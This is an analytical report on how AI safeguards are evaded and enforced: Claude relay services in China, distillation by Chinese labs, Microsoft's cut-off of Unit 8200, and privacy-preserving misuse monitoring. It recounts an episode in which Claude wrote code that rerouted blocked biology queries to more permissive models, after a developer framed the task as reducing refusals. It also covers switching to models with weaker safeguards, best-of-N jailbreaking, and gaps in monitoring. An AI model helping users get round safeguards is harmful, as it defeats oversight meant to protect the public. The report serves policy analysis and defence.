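Operators keep prices low partly by collecting free trial credits and dividing one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Accounts bought with stolen cards cost operators almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from theft. Some operators may also make money from their customers' data or cut costs by supplying a cheaper model than they advertise.

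Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspected were linked to China rose in the days after American developers released new models. Customers may have wanted the latest model quickly, but the company says its data can't confirm the cause.

### Team Cymru's count of relays

Team Cymru, a security company that analyses internet traffic, published a study of these relays in September 2026. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the researchers confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data and later raised the count to more than 80,000. Some of the increase may come from a longer search rather than new relays.

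Of the first 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran one free program and 1,353 ran its predecessor. The same developer made both. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so most of the system would survive even if the largest host removed all of its relays.

The researchers looked more closely at a cluster of relays on rented servers in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays there. Over eight days in late August, they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven.

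Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The other relays may have used additional middlemen or served other developers' models.

Team Cymru could not see any prompts or answers, so it could not tell whether the traffic involved distillation, some other abuse or ordinary work. Large uploads could come from large-scale automated querying or from coding assistants, which upload far more than they download because they resend files and earlier conversation with each request and often get short answers back. The study doesn't show how many people use relays, since a whole office can share one internet address. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies.

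### Refusals and classifiers behind a relay

Claude's refusals and classifiers still apply to requests sent through a relay. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

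The classifier blocked every exchange connected with those requests. The platform's developer then changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for the change because the developer had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

In another case, a researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so all the exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

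Refusals and classifiers also fail to stop some misuse by relay customers, as they do with official customers. One relay customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the work focused on weakening a virus. A Chinese app studio with access through resellers used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude almost never refused because the instructions looked like ordinary role play.

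### What Anthropic can see and whom it can ban

The country rule failed in all of these cases. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research projects. The rule was failing to exclude the institutions it targets, though most of the projects were ordinary civilian science.

Monitoring works less well because a relay mixes its customers' requests. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic saw one account with a randomly generated email address and an American connection. Anthropic could still read what the customers wrote, and the application showed that the work was for a state-associated laboratory. But the chikungunya platform also hid its content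 by using a service with zero data retention.

A relay can also disguise which country a user is in. Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026, and Qian implies that relays partly explain this.

In May, Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya platform and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through other companies that offered zero data retention. Qian says suppliers can replace a banned relay within hours, so even the customer whose request caused the ban may notice only a short interruption.

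Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban the whole group at once. It also requires users it finds suspicious to verify their identity or lose access. These checks make accounts more expensive to supply, but according to Qian, agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the identity checks in person. Someone could later use those people's faces and documents for fraud, so enforcing the rule may harm people who have never used Claude.

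### Whether customers get the model they paid for

This assumes that the relay sends requests to Claude, which a customer can't easily check. An operator can save money by supplying a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on three of those services.

They sent each service a set of questions designed to reveal which model was answering. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 gave answers that matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services advertised OpenAI's GPT-5 but seemed to supply a small model from Z.AI's GLM family. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3 percent of the time.

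In four of the 11 cases, the mismatch does not look like fraud, because the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, which a cheating operator would have little reason to supply. The biggest loss of quality came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed the identity test. It answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only 37 percent through the three services, and the researchers could not establish why.

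Customers of relay services can't count on getting the developer's refusals, although the answers they get instead are not always more harmful. Under one jailbreak, GPT-5-mini's answers scored 0.02 for harmfulness through the official API and 0.04 through one relay service. Under another, Gemini's scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the relay services.

Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude, so their figures don't show how often operators of Claude relays cheat. A second study, *KBF* (2026), found that 7 of 28 relay connections were inconsistent with the advertised model, mostly where the operator claimed to supply an expensive closed model.

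Claude can also be substituted for a Chinese model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA, had loaded footage from a surveillance archive and asked whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. Anthropic's ban could hardly have deterred someone who believed he was using a Chinese model.

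### Operators reading customers' prompts

Relay operators can read everything that passes through their servers, including source code, private documents and the model's answers. The latest version of the program that most relays run has a feature for auditing prompts. A customer who uses a relay to avoid Anthropic's monitoring gives the same material to a stranger. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services and found that individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of them.

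Qian reports that Chinese developers believe some operators sell these records as training data for other models, but she could not verify systematic sales. Anthropic later alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. It also accused MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running a relay through a shell company. That relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax set it up to collect training data.

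### Distillation as a second way out

A relay gives people access to Claude itself, whereas distillation transfers some of Claude's abilities to a different model. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that developers now commonly use distillation to create training data. Academic researchers also distil commercial models, and companies largely accept this if the resulting model will not compete with them. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns, usually run through fake accounts.

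In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Its September figures are much larger. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts in February.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | Trained Qwen models on Claude's written reasoning |
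| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | Forwarded customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Forwarded some customers' requests and collected Claude's reasoning |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up captured reasoning for training GLM |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | Put its own users' conversations through Claude again |

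These figures come from the company that says it was the victim, and outsiders cannot fully check them. Relays also make it hard to tell who sent each request. For example, some accounts in Alibaba's network carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

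The advisory also made a stronger claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Token counts can't support this claim, which would require evidence of how much distillation contributed to the companies' models.

China's embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Detailed replies from the companies are hard to find.

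### Whether the student model inherits refusals

If the answers collected from Claude include many refusals, a model trained on them will probably learn to refuse similar requests. But a company that wants Claude's programming skill will mostly collect solved programming problems, and can delete any refusals it finds. Claude's classifiers stay on the server, so they can't carry over to the new model.

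Anthropic said in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, as Fox News reported, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in his April memo that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols", a phrase quoted by ASIS International. His wording suggests that the safeguards transfer with the data and that somebody then removes them, whereas Anthropic says they do not transfer.

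No independent measurement seems to support either claim. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, which would fit Anthropic's account, but Moonshot may have done little safety training. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's plainly malicious requests, so a company accused of distilling Claude can release a model that refuses. Outsiders don't know whether those refusals came from Claude's answers or from Z.AI's own training. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on Claude's answers, with the refusals removed for only one copy.

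Dangerous abilities may transfer more easily. Anthropic says its experiments show that a distilled model can get better at biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning helps with both.

Safeguards on the server can still limit what a company collects. According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to obtain hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up after the model's cyber safeguards interfered. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has since made Claude summarise its reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training.

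### Whether the ban reduces oversight

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users. Each new check creates business for people who sell ways around it, and Anthropic can no longer tell who sent a request. A terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same market as a student. On this view, the ban makes Claude harder to oversee, because many Chinese users would otherwise have ordinary accounts that Anthropic could monitor and suspend individually.

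Anthropic instead concludes from the same evasion that it should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to trusted users, because, it says, classifiers can't reliably judge a biologist's intentions from technical text. To do this, it needs information about the customer and the institution, and it has to store at least some data. Opening Claude to China also wouldn't address Anthropic's original concern, because the Chinese government could compel a company just as easily if it had an official account.

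If Anthropic lifted the ban, the amount of oversight it regained would depend partly on price. Relays charge a tenth of the official price or less, even though prohibition normally makes a product more expensive, so many customers would probably keep using them. People with something to hide would probably stay too, although they might be easier to spot if enough ordinary users left the relays.

An official service would also need the Chinese government's approval. China requires public AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and Claude would have to meet the same political rules as DeepSeek's chatbot. Relays break the registration rule as well as Anthropic's ban. When Qian wrote her essay, the government showed little interest in stopping developers from using American models. Most small relays went unpunished, but larger ones ran a greater risk.

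Feldman would rather the US government pursue the resellers, and argues that it already has the means to do so. American authorities can't easily act against an office in Haidian, but the relays that Team Cymru examined most closely ran on rented servers in the United States.

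## Microsoft's terms of service and Israel's Unit 8200

Whereas Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to anyone in China, Microsoft sold cloud and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense on terms that forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. In September 2025 it disabled some of those services after finding signs that an Israeli military unit had broken these terms, though it never looked at the unit's data.

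### The first reports and Microsoft's first review

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rents out storage and computing power and sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, used internal company data to work out how much of these services the Israeli military was buying. In March 2024, the military used Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024, the data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes, or 13.6 million gigabytes.

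An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages. Analysts could then check the results against the military's own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations of Arabic. The military replied that its analysts examine targets independently and that AI produces more targets faster without reducing accuracy.

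OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which had bought OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI's policy prohibited customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people, although the company had dropped a general ban on military use about a year earlier. The data showed that the military used OpenAI models heavily, but not which models it used or what it used them for.

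On 15 May 2025 Microsoft published the results of an internal review and of further fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. But Microsoft also admitted that the reviews did not cover how customers use its software on their own servers or the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers, because it cannot see either.

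*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft did not tell the AP whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, called the company's statement a publicity stunt and demanded the full report.

### The stored phone calls

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation on 6 August, that Israel's military signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

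+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area within Azure. The unit previously had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but on Azure it could store those of millions of people. The stated ambition was "a million calls an hour".

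The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. That is enough to hold about 200 million hours of audio, but the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

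Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military later denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. The denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud services and language translation, among other things.

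### What the second review concluded

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new allegations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the review had found evidence for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including signs that the ministry had kept data on Azure servers in the Netherlands and had used AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some subscriptions of a unit within the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but the Guardian identified it as Unit 8200.

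Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out in June 2026 and leaves the factual findings unchanged. It adds that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had been consistent with the terms, but it doesn't include the ministry's answer or state outright that the ministry broke the terms. Microsoft had been more direct in an earlier reply to critics, where it wrote that some of the ministry's use had "violated our terms of service" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*).

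By then, Microsoft had also examined its Israeli branch. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that a team from abroad investigated how reliably the branch had informed headquarters about its work for the defence establishment. The branch's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 along with several other managers. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that some employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

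Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, more guidance for staff and a way for them to report misuse anonymously. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some foreign countries. This may be important because an employee with a foreign clearance could presumably learn what a project is for and be forbidden to tell headquarters.

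### Enforcing a rule without reading the data

Smith wrote that Microsoft does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead used the company's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages.

A cloud company has to measure each customer's use to charge for it. It can therefore know, without opening any files, how many terabytes a subscription holds, which country they are stored in, how long they have been there, and how much translation or AI use the customer has paid for. Emails may also show what the customer said it wanted. They could have been revealing in this case, because an intelligence source told +972 that Unit 8200 had informed Microsoft's Israeli managers that it was running out of space for audio files.

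Such records can't establish what is in the files. Thousands of terabytes in Amsterdam could be intercepted calls, drone footage or payroll backups. The records show even less about the use of AI models. A bill for translating a million words would look the same whether the words came from private phone calls or an equipment manual, and it wouldn't show what an analyst did with the translation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the investigation therefore left open what data the military had stored on Azure and how it had used that data in operations.

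The journalists' sources could say what the recordings were and what officers did with them, and Microsoft could check whether the amounts, places and services matched their account. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The combined evidence was enough for a company deciding whether to keep supplying a customer, though it might not have satisfied a court.

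Such records are much less useful for clearing a customer than for confirming a detailed accusation. The first review also relied on documents and employees, and found nothing wrong three months before the Guardian's report. In July 2026 the Catholic justice group IPJC (2026) published a shareholder proposal complaining that the Guardian, not Microsoft's own human rights checks, had identified the misuse. In December 2025, shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess those checks.

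### Whose rules apply when Microsoft sells another company's model

OpenAI could not have done this investigation itself. Microsoft states in its current data privacy documentation that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, that the models do not interact with OpenAI's services, and that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft looks for breaches of its own code of conduct and product terms. If OpenAI's policy forbids a use that Microsoft's terms allow, nothing in this arrangement would alert OpenAI to it.

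Use of some other models that Microsoft hosts is subject to the models' own licence terms, according to Microsoft's page on its model catalogue. The terms for image models from the German company Black Forest Labs give that developer the right to enforce them against Azure customers, and require customers to pass protective terms on to their own users (Microsoft's model-specific terms). This avoids one weakness of Llama's licence, which may not bind downstream users. But Black Forest Labs would still need to find out about a breach, and it is Microsoft that processes the prompts.

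Microsoft sells Claude through Azure, but Anthropic operates the model and processes the data. On AWS's Bedrock, Anthropic cannot see prompts or answers. How much of the same model's use a developer can see therefore depends on which cloud company the customer chose.

| Models on Azure | Rules on use | Who runs the model and processes prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Microsoft's code of conduct and product terms | Microsoft |
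| Other models under their own licence terms | The model's licence, which some developers can enforce directly | Microsoft |
| Claude | Anthropic's usage policy | Anthropic |

### How a customer can avoid human review

For OpenAI's models on Azure, filters check each prompt and answer in real time. A separate system looks for patterns that suggest abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for closer review. Other AI models normally review the sample first, and Microsoft employees follow up where necessary. The employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager must approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees who do these reviews are also located there.

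Customers who do not want human reviewers reading their prompts, even under these conditions, can apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing prompts and answers for human review, and no employee reads them. AI models may still check the traffic as it passes. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. In an earlier version of its guidance, from July 2025, Microsoft warned that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

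This option is open only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and who meet further requirements. Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. The same customers can apply to turn the filters partly or fully off. A defence ministry is a large customer that would probably have an account team, and it has obvious reasons to stop a foreign company's staff from reading its prompts. In its published findings, Microsoft doesn't mention whether the Israeli ministry had either exemption.

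Human review might not have caught the surveillance anyway. It covers what customers send to the AI models, not the files they store, and a filter would not obviously flag a request to translate a conversation. Microsoft's documentation also did not mention AI review until November 2024, eight months after the peak in Israeli use that the AP found. Designs that detect misuse without letting the provider see content would have the same difficulty if each request looks innocent.

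### What the cut-off changed

The recordings had probably left the Netherlands weeks before Microsoft acted. Sources told the Guardian that as much as 8,000 terabytes appeared to have moved out of the country within days of the August report, seven weeks before the cut-off, and that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data to AWS. CBS News asked Amazon and the Israeli military about this for *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review*, but neither answered. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure*, rights groups instead refer to an allegation that Microsoft helped move the data to Israel. Microsoft's final report cites only press coverage for the planned move, so once the data had left Azure, Microsoft apparently knew only what the press had reported about it.

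Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing, Fabian reports in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. A security official told the AP that the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible given how much warning the unit had. One of +972's sources had said that buying its own servers would have been considerably cheaper for the unit than using Azure.

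The ministry also kept most of its other Microsoft services. The Associated Press's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. In June 2026 the company confirmed that it was still selling the ministry Azure and AI services, including language translation.

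Still, the cut-off forced the unit to find somewhere else to store an enormous archive, and the unit could no longer use the disabled AI services with it. Relay operators in China replace a banned Claude account within hours, but few companies can store thousands of terabytes of secret recordings, and any that does can expect questions from journalists. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in May 2026 that the ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale and that defence IT units had already moved much of their infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Microsoft therefore lost business by enforcing its rule, which may make other cloud companies less willing to enforce theirs.

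### The dispute over Microsoft's decision

Smith presented the decision as an ordinary commercial one. He wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, chooses what to sell and to whom. He said the company had applied its rule against mass surveillance of civilians in every country for more than two decades, and that its work protecting Israel from cyberattacks would continue.

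Hossam Nasr, an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid whom Microsoft had fired after a protest, called the cut-off a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that it affected only a few services used by one unit. His group wants Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military. It dismissed the final report as another attempt at whitewashing, according to HG's *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation* (2026). In *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), Human Rights Watch welcomed the cut-off as an important first step and asked for a review of all the company's business with Israeli authorities. Access Now and the other signatories complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended, so outsiders could not judge how much had changed.

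Ynet's account of the Israeli side shows more concern than the official's. It describes serious harm from the country's reliance on global software companies and a "dangerous precedent" for its technology industry, and attributes Microsoft's actions partly to a well-funded pressure campaign.

After the first review, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University compared Microsoft's terms to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it may use its tanks for. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, thinks such a company can be a useful check on government surveillance, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security, especially in wartime, and intelligence agencies that have just failed to prevent an attack are under pressure to collect more. But Berger also doubts how well companies can judge which surveillance is abusive. He asks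 whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself, should also worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel.

Berger expects security agencies to avoid private suppliers, particularly foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that human rights laws in Europe could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. So far, the defence ministry seems to have moved away from Microsoft rather than from foreign companies in general. Amazon and Google are also American, but they agreed to build data centres in Israel under a 2021 contract called Nimbus. The Decoder says these data centres were meant to keep government and security data out of foreign regulators' reach.

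## Monitoring misuse without holding customers' data

Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 without opening the unit's files, but only after journalists had reported what was in them. AI developers would rather find misuse themselves. To detect some kinds of misuse, they need to store customers' prompts and the model's answers for a while and analyse them together. Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't easily let an outside company keep such records, especially a foreign one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a system meant to solve this problem by having the provider's software analyse records that the customer controls.

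### Misuse that shows only across requests

Classifiers that check traffic as it passes usually judge one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that spans several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could mean that someone is preparing an attack.

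Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. The use of stolen login details is also hard to detect from single requests, because the thief's requests look much like an employee's. The misuse may show only as a change in how the account is normally used.

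AI agents add to the problem because they work for long periods and can divide a task among themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated work to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent can also misbehave when its user means no harm, for instance by continuing after being told to stop.

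Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some record of earlier activity. His comments appear in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report on OpenAI's system by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice an account that repeatedly triggers them. It would have much less evidence if every request in an attack had passed the classifiers.

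### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for approved partners, Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic required 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for both, on every platform that offered them. The rule also covers later models that Anthropic considers similarly capable, which by November included Fable 5.2. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

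By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them under certain conditions, such as when software flags possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). Customers who objected could keep using older Claude models on the old terms, but could not use the most capable model.

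The change most affected customers of Amazon's Bedrock, many of whom had chosen it because developers could not see their data there. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that they had no advance notice and could use the new models only in a mode that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic. Companies in regulated industries would have had to amend contracts, update their lists of data suppliers and reconsider their legal basis for handling the data. A German user called the rule a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Another user handled patient data, which American law allows a company to share only under a special contract. He had one with AWS but not with Anthropic.

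In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. This explanation is believable, since a company has little reason to annoy its best customers without a purpose, but it doesn't justify the specific retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why it chose 30 days.

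Forrester noted that the 30-day period matches the one in a White House executive order on sharing advanced models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government access were now closely related. The order's framework is voluntary and covers models rather than customers' prompts, so the match is weak evidence of any connection.

By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of August, AWS offered its current mode, which keeps the records with AWS. This addressed the objection to sharing data with Anthropic but did not help customers who could not let any outsider read their prompts.

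### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including eight members of a security group for large American banks. Help Net Security describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. Most of the customers Anthropic named are American, so it is hard to tell how well the design would suit a German insurer or an Indian hospital.

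When a customer's employee sends a request to Claude, the usual classifiers check it on the way. The system then transfers the prompt and answer to storage the customer rents from a cloud company. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. The customer decides who may open the records, logs each access and encrypts the records with its own keys.

Monitoring software analyses recent traffic together. Anthropic says the software detects signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop hacking or biological weapons capabilities, and signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security staff can collect from their storage or feed into the software they use for other alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so staff have to look up the conversations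 in their own records.

Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and Anthropic may not use them to train models or classifiers. This protects customers, but it also leaves Anthropic without examples that could help it reduce false alarms, unless customers volunteer them.

Who runs the monitoring depends on where the customer buys Claude. On Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company runs it and the data stays within that company's systems. Customers can choose customer-controlled storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review independently of one another. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays for storage.

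Anthropic opened a public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026), published on the 24th. Support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come. Customers must apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access.

In the meantime, Anthropic has allowed eligible customers to use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal work. AWS says this arrangement ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. Anthropic has therefore temporarily given up much of the monitoring it had called essential for these customers. It may have judged them unlikely to misuse the models, but someone else could still do so with login details stolen from a trusted bank.

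### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In that system, a customer with zero data retention keeps the records on machines it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the records itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

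In both versions, software analyses related exchanges together. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disputes the decision can investigate the alert in its own records and choose what to show OpenAI. The exception is images flagged because they may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for people to check even under zero data retention, because American law requires it to report such material.

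Gogia said the companies differed over who holds the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He said this before Anthropic announced its new system, in which the customer both receives the alert and investigates it.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By early December it did not appear to have published the paper or announced a general launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not public.

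The paper would need to explain how the software can read records that OpenAI's staff cannot. One possible answer is confidential computing, which Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. In confidential computing, a processor runs software in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Through remote attestation, the processor can also give a customer signed proof of which program is running. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A customer who has checked one version of the monitoring software would have to check or trust every later one.

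### Forty requests from five accounts

How well software can detect misuse depends heavily on which records it can combine, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker wants help breaking into a hospital's network and splits the work into 40 requests, eight from each of five accounts. An ordinary programmer might send any of these requests, but attackers send them slightly more often, so each one multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.3. There is one attack for every 10,000 harmless projects, so after *n* requests the odds are 1.3ⁿ to 10,000.

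| What the software can analyse together | Requests | Chance that this is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 | 0.01% |
| One account | 8 | 0.08% |
| All five accounts | 40 | 78% |

Checking requests one at a time would not stop the attacker here, because a classifier strict enough to do so would also block almost every programmer. Analysing each account separately would hardly help either.

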